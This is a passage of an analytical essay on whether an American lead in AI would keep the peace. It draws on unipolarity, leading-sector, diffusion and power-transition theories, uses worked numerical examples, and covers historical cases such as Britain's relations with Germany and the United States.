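The last row means that the United States was at war in 13 of 22 years: 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo) and every year from 2001 to 2011 (Afghanistan, with Iraq from 2003). Eleven of those 13 years were consecutive, beginning with the response to a terrorist attack.

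Wohlforth objected that counting years at war was a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". He also pointed out that both wars soon became campaigns against insurgents, fought with the consent of new, internationally recognised governments. If we count only the years in which American forces were fighting another state's government (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), the figure drops to four of 22, or 18%, the same as in the period with several great powers.

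The table may also overstate how much more often the United States was at war after the Cold War. Monteiro's Cold War total of 14 great-power years at war fits Korea (1950–53), Vietnam (1965–73) and the Soviet invasion of Hungary (1956). If those are the wars he counted, the United States itself was at war in 13 of 44 years, about 30%. Its share of years at war then roughly doubled after the Cold War, rather than nearly quadrupling as the table suggests.

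Wohlforth called unipolarity the most peaceful system ever by other measures, such as the number of wars or a person's chance of dying in one. Wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine have made that claim harder to defend since he wrote in 2012. But he and Monteiro measured different things, and a leader can fight often even while fewer people worldwide die in war.

The United States kept fighting weaker opponents after Monteiro's count ended. US forces joined the bombing of Libya in 2011, fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria from 2014, stayed in Afghanistan until 2021 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, while North Korea kept its weapons and the United States has not attacked it. Other governments can conclude that nuclear weapons help deter an American attack.

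Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 show another limit. Wohlforth had warned that his argument applied less when a regional power threatened a small state without close ties to the leading state. The United States armed Ukraine but did not send its own troops to fight a nuclear-armed Russia.

Formal balancing was slow to appear. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed the Iraq war at the United Nations but formed no military alliance against the United States. Scholars call such diplomatic resistance soft balancing. Balancing has since increased. China has built the world's largest navy by number of ships, Russia and China declared a partnership without limits in 2022, and Russia signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea in 2024.

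China's large-scale military buildup is hard to reconcile with Wohlforth's 1999 claim that no state was likely to be able to challenge the United States "for many decades". *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) maintains that the world is still unipolar and that America, though less dominant, remains safely ahead of China. If so, overwhelming superiority has not prevented the buildup; otherwise, unipolarity lasted only two or three decades. Waltz and Layne seem to have been right that a counterweight would emerge, but Layne expected it too soon.

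The absence of great-power war is the best evidence for Wohlforth's argument, but it has other possible causes. The Cold War superpowers also avoided direct war, although neither was clearly dominant. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) argues that nuclear weapons still deter the major powers from direct war and could make even the end of American dominance more peaceful than earlier transitions. Growing trade is another possible cause. *Globalization and American Power*, in The National Interest, points out that economic ties give countries more to lose from war, though fear and national honour can still outweigh those ties.

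Every year since 1991 has combined American superiority with nuclear deterrence and extensive trade, and we have no unipolar world without nuclear weapons to compare this period with. Monteiro himself thought the period too short to test theories of this kind. The record fits Wohlforth's theory, but it might have looked much the same if nuclear weapons alone had deterred challengers.

### What kind of AI lead could deter a rival

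Wohlforth's argument requires superiority in many fields, so that a rival cannot offset weakness in one with strength in another. When Monteiro described the American position in 2011, the United States accounted for almost half of the world's military spending and had an ocean-going navy superior to all others combined. A lead of six or seven months in model capability is much narrower. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson argues that a country can influence major international decisions with enough "good enough" technology, and he doubts that America's technological lead would decide a war with China. A slightly worse model running in thousands of drones may matter more than a better one that few military units have.

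Superiority also has to be visible to rivals to deter them. Rivals can count ships by satellite, and a test explosion shows that a nuclear weapon works. Public tests of AI models measure how well the models write software or solve mathematical problems, which is only indirectly related to how a war would go. A company or government may also keep its best model private. It has good reason to hide cyber capabilities, because demonstrating an attack could reveal the software flaw it uses and let the target repair it. The capabilities most useful in a surprise attack may therefore do the least to deter rivals.

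In the earlier bargaining example, an error of 15 percentage points on each side was enough to rule out a settlement. Uncertainty about military AI could easily cause errors of that size. American leaders may believe that their models have given them a large advantage, while Chinese leaders believe that the advantage is small or that they have found a way around it. A real lead could then fail to deter a challenger, and leaders who wrongly believe they are ahead could act recklessly.

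Even a broad and visible lead might be easy to offset. China already has nuclear weapons, so by Monteiro's definition it can deter the United States, unless AI allows one country to destroy another's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Monteiro thought it unlikely that a state would gain this capability against every other state, but said that it might turn a unipolar system into a hegemonic one, in which the leader controls how other states behave abroad. His theory would then no longer apply. Such a capability would be close to a decisive strategic advantage, and the years since 1991 offer no evidence about how a world with one would work.

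AI is spreading so rapidly that, according to He and colleagues, one great power or coalition is unlikely to monopolise a foolproof offensive capability in the near term. They allow that a breakthrough giving one side such a monopoly could upset their otherwise hopeful forecast. A smaller lead might give the United States many advantages without making China any more afraid of war than it already is.

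### Whether AI would make small wars cheaper

An AI lead could matter more against countries without nuclear weapons. Autonomous drones could replace some pilots and soldiers, and software could find targets faster than human analysts. The leading country would then expect to lose fewer of its own people in an attack. If it expected fifty deaths instead of a thousand, its government might agree to remove a hostile regime that it would otherwise have left in place.

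But recent American wars have been most expensive after the initial attack. Coalition troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in three weeks in 2003. Wohlforth attributes well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all US wars since 1990 to the long struggles against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. AI may help an occupying army translate documents or track suspects, but it is much less clear that it would help build a government that people accept. If AI mostly makes invading easier, leaders may start more wars while underestimating the casualties and spending that follow.

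Cheaper wars would also weaken one of the main restraints on a dominant state. In Wohlforth's view, unipolarity permits American interventions but does not dictate them, and he hoped the experience of Iraq would make Washington more cautious, as Korea and Vietnam had. Monteiro likewise thought the mounting cost of wars might eventually lead the dominant state to disengage. Both expectations depend on wars being painful for the country that starts them.

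A weaker state that expects to lose quickly may give in, so more American power could lead to fewer wars and more concessions. This would keep the peace but limit that state's freedom to choose its own policies. Other governments might build cheap drones or seek nuclear weapons before the United States could stop them. Monteiro regards nuclear acquisition as nearly irreversible, because it protects a regime against coercion or overthrow from then on. An AI lead that made small states easier to attack could give more of them a reason to seek nuclear weapons.

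## How technological leads are gained and lost

Arguments about hegemonic stability and deterrence start with a state that is already ahead and leave out how it got there or how long it will stay. Scholars have two main explanations for how a state gets ahead. In the first, it pioneers a new industry and controls it for a time. In the second, it puts a new technology to use across its whole economy. An American lead of a few months in AI models matters a great deal under the first explanation and much less under the second.

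### Leading sectors and long cycles

A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did in the late eighteenth century. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who says that great powers have become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

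A technology can become much less profitable for the country that invented it even as it becomes more important to the world. Suppose only one country's companies can build a new machine. They sell 100,000 a year at $1,000 each, and each costs $600 to make, so they earn $40 million a year. The government can tax these profits to pay for a navy, and investors can lend them abroad. Twenty years later, foreign companies build the machine too. World sales have doubled and the original companies still sell 100,000 a year, but competition has pushed the price down to $620, so they now earn $2 million a year.

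In Gilpin's account, the spread of technology weakens a dominant state because its rivals can adopt the latest methods without paying for the failed experiments that led to them, and they have fewer old factories to scrap. The leader can stay ahead only by finding a new industry before the profits from the last one disappear.

George Modelski and William Thompson extended this idea to five centuries of history in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). They describe long cycles of about a hundred years, each with one leading state: Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States. Each cycle contains two waves of new industries, with a long period of major war between them. The first wave makes a state rich enough to win the war, and victory lets it set the rules under which the second wave grows. In the American cycle, the first wave was steel, chemicals and electricity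 before 1914, and the second was cars, aircraft and electronics after 1945.

This account links technological leadership directly to war, because a new wave of industries changes which states can hope to lead. But five cycles are a small sample, and a scholar who already knows which state won can usually find an industry in which it was ahead. Germany fits the account poorly. Before 1914 its companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes and were among the leaders in electrical equipment, yet Germany did not become the next hegemon.

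### Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the leading-sector account is based on the wrong technologies and the wrong stage of their development. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely. He told The Wire China that such a technology can keep improving and has uses in many industries. It also makes other inventions more useful, as electricity did for machine tools.

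A country can gain more from using a technology widely than from holding an early monopoly on it. Suppose a new industry makes up 5% of a country's economy and is 40% more productive than its foreign competitors. That advantage raises national output by about 2%. If another country uses the same technology to become 10% more productive in industries that make up 60% of its economy, its output rises by 6%, even though none of its companies leads the world.

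Wide adoption of a new technology takes decades, because businesses have to rebuild factories, retrain staff and agree on standards. According to Ding, it also requires large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs. A country can have a few laboratories that invent a technology but not enough people to install it.

| | Leading-sector account | Diffusion account |
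|---|---|---|
| Where power comes from | High profits in a few new industries | Higher productivity in many industries |
| When it comes | Early, while few others have the technology | Decades later, after businesses reorganise |
| What a country needs | Pioneering inventors and companies | A broad supply of engineers, and common standards |
| What to measure in AI | The best models and who sells them | How much ordinary businesses gain from using AI |

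The Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary from Ding's university, lists the three industrial revolutions he uses to compare the accounts.

**Britain.** In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands in the first industrial revolution to the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanisation through the economy. Histories of the period often concentrate instead on cotton, the fast-growing new industry. The timing supports his account, since Britain's advantage grew gradually and even steam engines added little to productivity before about 1830. So does the comparison with France, which had better elite engineering schools and many important inventors but fewer mechanics who could build, repair and improve machines.

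The United States and Germany both gained on Britain between 1870 and 1914, but the United States became the most productive. By Ding's account, the writer Chang Che notes, American companies pioneered fewer than a third of the key innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American industry used more machinery per worker than British or German industry did, American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and manufacturers adopted common screw sizes. Electricity came too late to explain that lead. Most factories gained little from it until the 1920s, when they rearranged their floors around machines with their own motors.

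**Japan and the United States.** By the late 1980s Japanese companies held about half the world semiconductor market and dominated consumer electronics. If leading sectors decide who dominates, Japan should have overtaken the United States, as many Americans then feared. But American productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s while Japan's economy stagnated. Ding argues that this happened because American businesses adopted computers more widely and American universities trained far more people in computer science. He also compares countries statistically and finds that those with broader university training in software engineering used computers more.

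The American and Japanese cases are the strongest evidence against the leading-sector account, because it predicts the wrong winner in each. They are less conclusive as evidence for diffusion. The United States also had a huge domestic market, abundant resources and mass immigration before 1914, while Japan had a financial crash in the early 1990s and an ageing population. Rich countries can afford to adopt more technology, so wealth may cause diffusion as well as result from it.

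Ding's theory also explains only economic power. A country could lag in productivity and still gain a military advantage from an invention that its rivals lack, and the theory doesn't predict whether they would fight over it. It does imply that countries behind the leader will still be able to compete for the economic gains from AI for years after the first powerful models appear.

*AI wars*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, suggests that this period could be short because people who want to use AI don't have to wait for a power line or for someone to invent an electric motor. A chatbot can reach a new user in seconds, but a hospital or factory takes longer because it has to connect its records, test the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Ding's theory is mostly about those slower changes.

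### How large the American lead is

American models are only modestly ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six to seven months. The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt put it at about six months for advanced chatbots and software tools in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, according to Infobae. They think China leads in robotics and industrial automation.

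The gap in models has also been fairly stable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best model for its own use may be further ahead than they show. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for a time in 2026, according to the column on *AI wars*.

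Chinese open-weight models also reduce America's lead over other countries. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes Chinese laboratories as the world's main publishers of such models, and any country with enough chips can download and run them. America's lead over much of the world is therefore similar to its lead over China.

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. CFR puts its share of the world's AI chip cluster performance at about 75% as of May 2025, and China's at 15%. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) also puts the two countries' combined share of computing power at 90%. The split between them may have changed since 2025 because both are building data centres quickly.

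The American lead in models is shorter than a fivefold advantage in computing might suggest. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year. A country with a fifth of the computing power would then take about 18 months to match the leader, all else equal. The observed gap is less than half that. Chinese companies may be using their chips more efficiently, concentrating them on fewer projects or copying American work. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models.

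China has plentiful electricity and a near-monopoly on rare earths but still cannot make the most advanced chips, according to Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt. The United States has leading chips but too few minerals, and its electricity grid cannot keep up with its data centres. American technology companies have committed more than $600 billion to capital spending in 2026, while Beijing reportedly plans to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese figure excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba.

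Adoption matters most in Ding's theory, but it is also the hardest part to measure. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age people in the United States and 16% in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025. But the estimate relies largely on data from Microsoft's own products, which are less common in China, and it doesn't measure how much more users produce. In industry, by contrast, China installed more than half of the world's new robots in 2024, several times as many as the United States, although many robots use little AI.

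Ding thinks the United States spreads technology better than China does. In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", he found that China ranked around 14th in the world on average for its capacity to innovate but only around 47th for its capacity to spread innovations. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives a reason for caution about that ranking. China is short of chips and has concentrated on putting cheap models to use, so its present policy is trying to correct its weakness in diffusion. Sebastian Mallaby argues in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that the contest to spread AI may do more to decide the race than the contest to build the smartest model first.

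These differences fit Bauschard's point that one country need not lead in everything. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, likewise argues that the contest has no single endpoint and that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

### Why the lead might disappear

Leonard predicts that AI will become a commodity, which would be a faster version of the leading-sector pattern. When several companies offer models that do a job equally well, customers choose the cheapest and prices fall towards the cost of running them. No government can then gain much influence by withholding its own country's model. Alnajar points out that Brands, in his concluding chapter, says first movers are "eventually overtaken" but applies this to the leads of America's rivals and not to America's own.

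The column on *AI wars* reports that some large American companies are already turning to Chinese open-weight models to save money and to avoid showing their data to American laboratories. A model six months behind the best is good enough for many tasks, such as sorting invoices.

But AI models can become commodities without everything around them becoming one too. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* sees the deeper contest as being over the energy, chips, infrastructure and applications that make models useful at scale. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that software was cheap to reproduce on abundant hardware from the 1970s to the 2010s, but that progress in AI now requires scarce chips, minerals, power and capital. If they are right, individual models could get cheaper while the country with the most chips remained hard to catch. Leonard's argument is strongest against a lead that rests on models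 alone.

Followers can also catch up by copying the leader. Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned how English cotton mills worked, emigrated anyway in 1789 and soon helped to build one in Rhode Island. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb copied from an American design.

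AI offers copying methods that Slater did not have. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, so they could train their own models on the answers. This is Anthropic's own account, and it doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Ordinary espionage also continues. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese firms.

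Copying a better model's answers can keep a follower close but cannot put it ahead, because someone else has to build the better model first. Stolen weights would give a rival the model, but not the chips to run it for millions of people or the staff who know how to make the next one. Efforts to stop a rival from catching up can have mixed results. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chance that American chip controls encouraged innovation in China is no smaller than the chance that they held it back.

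A leader's own innovation can reduce its advantage. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much better than its predecessors that it made existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could then compete in the new type of ship without first matching Britain's older fleet. Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914, but it had to pay to rebuild its lead. An AI method that needed far fewer chips could similarly reduce the advantage of a country that led mainly because it owned more chips.

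### Why the lead might grow

Unlike steel, AI can help with the research that improves it. A laboratory can use its best model to write software, suggest experiments and check the results. If this speeds up its research, the next model arrives sooner and can help even more. CFR suggests that systems able to improve themselves rapidly could widen the gap between the AI powers and the rest until middle-sized countries could never catch up.

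Even with such a loop, progress can slow down, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of a model's capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling requires 50% more work than the last. If every doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next three take nine months, just under seven, and about five. If every doubling makes research only 20% faster, the next two take 15 months and almost 19.

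A fixed lead in time can become a larger lead in capability, which could make it much more valuable. In the accelerating case, a follower on the same path but six months behind is half a doubling behind when the leader completes its first doubling. When the leader completes its fourth, almost 33 months after the start, the follower is more than a whole doubling behind.

These numbers imply endless doublings within 48 months, which can't happen because the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up become the bottleneck. If writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days. Experiments need time on chips, so a laboratory with plenty of ideas but too few chips has to wait. This bottleneck would slow both countries, but China more, which makes computing power central to the case for a growing American lead.

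The follower may be able to do its research with someone else's model that is nearly as good as the leader's, especially if the weights have been published. The leader can withhold this help by keeping its best models private, but it then gives up some sales and some influence over countries that want access. The lead is most likely to grow if AI greatly accelerates research, chips remain scarce and the leader stops others from using or copying its strongest systems.

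Epoch's estimates show no clear trend in the gap between models over the three years to January 2026. Copying may have offset any help that AI gave the leader, or that help may have been too small to notice. Either way, this record tells us little about the next few years if, as Amodei wrote in September 2026, AI has only recently begun to speed up the development of its successors. Amodei runs a leading laboratory, which gives him inside knowledge but also a stake in the claim, and the example above shows how much depends on the size of the effect.

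Winter-Levy and Leicht observe that followers could catch up in past technological revolutions and warn that most countries might not be able to this time. If leads in AI erode, those countries can wait, buy cheap models later and still decide for themselves how to use them. But if leads compound, they could lose that choice by waiting, and China would have the same reason to worry.

### Whether the leader can afford it

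A leader can also fall behind because it runs out of money. Gilpin thought that a mature power tends to spend a growing share of its income on protection and consumption, which leaves less for investment. *The War for AI Might*, by Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, applies similar reasoning to AI. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, it describes an "imperial trilemma" in which a great power may be unable to maintain its global position, its technological lead and a high standard of welfare at home at the same time.

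*Hegemony on Credit*, an essay that the Russian site InoSMI translated under that title, uses Britain as a warning. British naval spending doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the Liberal government took on new social commitments such as the old-age pensions of 1908. After 1945, with debts from two world wars and a welfare state to pay for, Britain gave up much of its empire. The essay suggests that the AI race may be decided by which country can finance it rather than by which builds AGI first.

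The American budget gives them some support. In 2024 the federal government spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence, and they expect interest to reach twice the defence budget by about 2036. China also has large debts, much of them borrowed by local governments for infrastructure and property. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks that without regulation the only real constraints on the AI race are financial and physical.

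The British example shows that the three aims compete, but not that a country must always give one up. The government raised taxes on the wealthy in its 1909 budget to pay for battleships and pensions, and for a few years it paid for both. The two world wars damaged British finances far more than the naval race had.

The comparison is also weaker because taxpayers bought Britain's battleships, while investors pay for most American AI. CFR reports that Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Spending on data centres therefore doesn't directly take public money from pensions, though AI companies do compete with the government to borrow. The lead also depends on investors continuing to expect a profit, which they may not make if AI becomes a cheap commodity, as Leonard predicts.

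AI could also ease the trilemma by raising growth. For a government whose debt equals a year of national output, one extra percentage point of growth offsets a deficit of about 1% of output. But Actualno notes the authors' warning that the investment could worsen financial problems if the benefits arrive late. China's version of this risk is that too many companies build too much capacity and compete away their profits.

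The essay describes four ways either country could lose its position. A challenger could overtake it, as Germany and the United States overtook Britain in industry. The country could also exhaust its finances, stop innovating, or see its own citizens turn against the project. Opposition to data centres in Texas and Utah is an early example of this last danger. Mallaby's trilemma in the CFR podcast is closer to this danger, because calming an anxious public is one of its three competing goals, along with staying ahead of China and keeping innovation alive.

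If money runs short, Washington will have to make cuts, and commitments abroad may be the easiest to reduce because foreign allies, unlike pensioners, don't vote in American elections. Wohlforth's case for a peaceful unipolar world relied on those commitments. If America withdrew from them to protect its lead in AI, it could stay ahead in technology while doing less to keep the peace.

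## Why war risk may rise as a rival catches up

Wohlforth expected peace because no rival could hope to close the gap with the United States, but technological leads often close. In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory, the view that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied rival nears or passes the leader.

Organski argued that war is more likely when two rivals are roughly equal in power, because neither is sure to lose and each may think a war worth the gamble. The older balance-of-power doctrine held that equality keeps the peace, since neither side can be sure of winning. Organski agreed with theorists of hegemony that peace is more likely when one state is dominant. But they expect trouble when the leader no longer has the resources to maintain order, while he expected it when a particular rival catches up. By his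 reasoning, an American lead in AI is reassuring only if it keeps China from catching up in overall power.

### Population, productivity and political capacity

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler treated a state's power as the product of three things:

power = population × output per person × political capacity.

The first two multiplied give GDP. Political capacity is a government's ability to draw resources from its society and use them for its own purposes. Organski and Kugler estimated it by comparing the taxes a government collects with the amount expected from an economy of that size and kind. They wanted to explain why some poor states, such as North Vietnam, fought so much better than their GDP suggested.

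Suppose a hypothetical leader has 300 million people who each produce $40,000 a year, giving it a GDP of $12 trillion, and its political capacity is set at 1. A challenger has a billion people who each produce $10,000, but its government is weak, with a capacity of 0.6. Multiplying GDP in trillions by capacity gives the leader a power of 12 and the challenger a power of 6. If reforms raise the challenger's capacity to 0.96, its power reaches 80% of the leader's, the conventional threshold for parity, without any economic growth.

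Organski thought industrialisation drove most power transitions. A populous country that industrialises late will eventually overtake a smaller one that industrialised early, and the smaller one can do little to prevent it. In 1958, when China was among the poorest countries in the world, he expected it to become the most powerful and thought only the date was uncertain.

### Why parity is not enough

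Organski described world politics as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and many weaker states at the bottom. The dominant state and its friends make the rules, and most of the great powers are satisfied because they share in the benefits. A state that industrialises late arrives after the others have divided up those benefits. It may become very strong without gaining the markets, territory or rank it thinks it deserves. Small states may be even less satisfied, but they are too weak to do much about it.

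The theory therefore requires two conditions together, parity and dissatisfaction. Assume that a challenger's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two states' combined power, that new rules would be worth 100 to it, and that fighting would cost it 44. At half the leader's power it has a 33% chance of winning, so it expects to lose 11 by fighting. At 80% of the leader's power its chance is just over 44%, and it breaks even. At full equality it expects to gain 6. A satisfied state, for which new rules would be worth only 20, would expect to lose 34 even at equality. (I.e. half of 20, minus the cost of 44.)

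With these numbers, the threshold is 80%, but the theory doesn't require that value. The example also leaves out bargaining, and Organski had no good explanation for why a leader couldn't prevent the war by offering better rules.

The leading state can at least partly control how dissatisfied a rising state is. Giving the rising state more say in the rules can make parity less dangerous, though the leader loses some freedom by doing so. If the leader relies only on staying ahead, it has no plan for what to do if its rival catches up.

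### The original test

In their main test, Organski and Kugler measured power by national output. They took pairs of the strongest states between 1860 and 1975, divided the years into periods of roughly two decades, and checked whether each pair fought a major war.

| Power of the two states | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, with overtaking | 5 | 5 |

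All five wars occurred where one state was overtaking another. If the wars had been distributed at random among the 20 cases, this would have happened less than 2% of the time. But half of the overtakings passed without war, and no war occurred between equal states when neither was overtaking the other. In this sample, overtaking looks close to necessary for major war but far from sufficient.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. To count, a war had to meet strict criteria, including great powers on both sides and a loss of territory or population for the defeated. Only four wars since 1860 qualified: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. The five entries are not all independent, because a world war can supply several pairs of enemies. If they amount to three independent events, the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance rises to about 10%.

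The test also contradicted part of the theory. Organski had written in 1958 that an impatient challenger would attack before it caught up, but in the data, war came after the challenger had overtaken its rival. Either order is hard to explain, because a state that is growing faster than its rival will have better odds next year and so has reason to wait. The declining state has the stronger reason to hurry, and a separate body of theory deals with its motives.

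Organski and Kugler also found that great powers defeated in war usually returned to their pre-war path of growth within about 20 years, which they named the phoenix factor. West Germany and Japan are the familiar examples. We can't assume that a country would recover in the same way after a war, or a peace, that left its rival in sole control of superintelligence.

### Later tests

In a series of papers that began in 1991, Woosang Kim counted allies as part of each side's strength and extended the test back to 1648, long before industrialisation. He measured a state's satisfaction by how closely its alliances resembled the leader's. He found that war was more likely when the challenger was dissatisfied and the two sides, counting allies, were about equal in strength. Whether one state had overtaken the other through its own growth mattered much less than Organski had thought.

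In *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996), Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner used military spending to measure a challenger's dissatisfaction. They reasoned that a challenger whose spending grows unusually fast compared with the leader's is preparing to change the rules. They found that such growth, combined with parity, made war more likely among the great powers and within South America, where a local leader and its neighbours form a smaller hierarchy. Lemke later tested the idea in other regions and found broadly similar results, though they were weaker in Africa.

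DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, reviewed four decades of this research. They counted Lemke's regional work as progress because it made new, testable predictions. They were much less satisfied with the explanations of when these wars start, who starts them and what drives them. If scholars first predict that the challenger will attack before parity, and then also allow for an attack afterwards, their theory risks fitting any outcome.

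The measures of dissatisfaction have a similar problem. A government may build up its forces because it wants to overturn the order, or because it fears an attack. Arms build-ups also tend to precede wars whatever their cause, so the fact that they predict war is weak evidence that a state dislikes the rules. Alliances are also a poor guide when a state chooses its allies for local reasons. China probably counts as dissatisfied by Lemke and Werner's measure, since its military spending has grown faster than America's for most of this century, but that doesn't establish what it wants.

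Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject most of power transition theory. They find that Europe and the wider world have almost never had a hegemon, because no state could impose its preferred order on the other major powers for long. They also find that power transitions are very rare. If they are right, hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory both describe conditions that have hardly ever existed.

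Lebow's own data on wars since 1648, in *The Past and Future of War*, don't support power transition theory either. Rising and dominant powers in his cases went to war for standing far more often than for security or material gain. This finding still fits one of Organski's two conditions, because a state that fights for standing is dissatisfied with its rank. But it counts against the idea that such states calculate when they have become strong enough to fight.

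The first row of the table has held up best. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), which covered all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, not only the strongest, also found war less likely where one state was overwhelmingly stronger. The evidence that the moment of overtaking is especially dangerous is much weaker.

### Allison's twelve wars in sixteen transitions

The best-known version of the theory comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison called this pattern the Thucydides Trap. He found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of those cases ended in war.

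The phrase has since spread to writing on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses it for any rise in one state's power that alarms its rivals, and argues that states therefore try to preserve their relative power. This usage is looser than Organski's because it requires neither parity nor a dissatisfied challenger.

Allison's war rate of 75% depends on which cases are counted. He includes Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, when the Japanese economy was about a fifth the size of the American one. Organski and Kugler would not have called that parity. He also includes the Cold War, although by most estimates the Soviet economy never reached 80% of the size of America's. Another case is the rise of Germany within Europe since the 1990s, which few people expected to end in a war with Britain and France. Some of the cases concern leadership of a region and others leadership of the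 world.

Dropping doubtful cases can raise the rate of war as well as lower it. Without the three just mentioned, Allison's list has 11 wars in 13 cases, or about 85%, compared with 75% for the full list. Rivalries missing from the list are a more serious problem. Historians notice a rising power partly because it later fought someone, so they can easily miss rises that alarmed nobody. If Allison overlooked eight peaceful cases, adding them to the full list would lower the rate from 75% to 50%.

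Both of Graham Allison's cases since 1945 have been peaceful, while 12 of the 14 earlier ones ended in war. Nuclear weapons may have greatly reduced the risk of war, but two cases are too few to rule out luck. Organski and Kugler examined nuclear weapons in a chapter of *The War Ledger* and doubted that they had a large effect.

He and colleagues take hope from the most recent transition in the distribution of power, the end of the Cold War, when the system changed without a great-power war from two superpowers to one. But the Soviet Union was falling further behind the leader, which Organski thought safe, so the case is weak evidence about a challenger that is catching up. They regard American relative decline as unavoidable, and expect that crises with China, and perhaps a regional war over Taiwan, would not become a major war between the two countries.

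Even the original example is disputed. The historian Donald Kagan argued that Athenian power had hardly grown in the years before the Peloponnesian War, and that bad decisions in a few crises mattered more.

### Germany, the United States and Britain

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Britain's experience with Germany and the United States. Both countries caught up with Britain in the same half-century, but Britain went to war only with Germany.

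The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the German economy was 72% the size of Britain's in 1870 and 106% in 1913. Germany grew at about 2.8% a year in that period and Britain at 1.9%. By these figures, Germany reached rough parity in the early 1880s and overtook Britain around 1906, eight years before they went to war. (The comparison leaves out the British Empire. Including it would put Britain well ahead.) The two countries were near parity for about 30 years without fighting each other, so parity is little help in predicting when a war will start.

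Germany behaved like a dissatisfied power. From 1898 it built a large battle fleet, based across the North Sea from Britain, and it demanded a say in colonial questions, above all in Morocco. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and by 1914 the three were informally aligned against Germany.

The First World War began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, not as a German attempt to take Britain's place. Germany's leaders were more worried about Russia's growth than any other power's. Britain had effectively won the naval race by 1912, and its relations with Germany had improved somewhat. It joined the war after Germany invaded Belgium. Power transition theory correctly identifies Britain and Germany as enemies, but it doesn't explain much of the reason they fought.

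The United States rose faster. Maddison's estimates show its economy overtaking Britain's shortly after 1870, somewhat later than Krasner's date, and more than twice as large by 1913. The United States also made demands. In 1895 President Cleveland threatened to impose a border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and some American and British newspapers expected war.

Britain repeatedly gave way to the United States. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British judge on a tribunal about the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada. The Royal Navy then withdrew most of its ships from American waters and stopped planning seriously for a war there.

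Scholars who defend the theory explain the lack of war between Britain and the United States by saying that the United States was satisfied with the British order. It shared Britain's language and much of its politics, and it profited from British trade and capital. This is partly true, but an observer in 1895 could easily have called the United States dissatisfied, since it was taxing British goods heavily and pushing Britain out of the Western Hemisphere. The main evidence that it was satisfied is the same lack of war that its satisfaction is supposed to explain.

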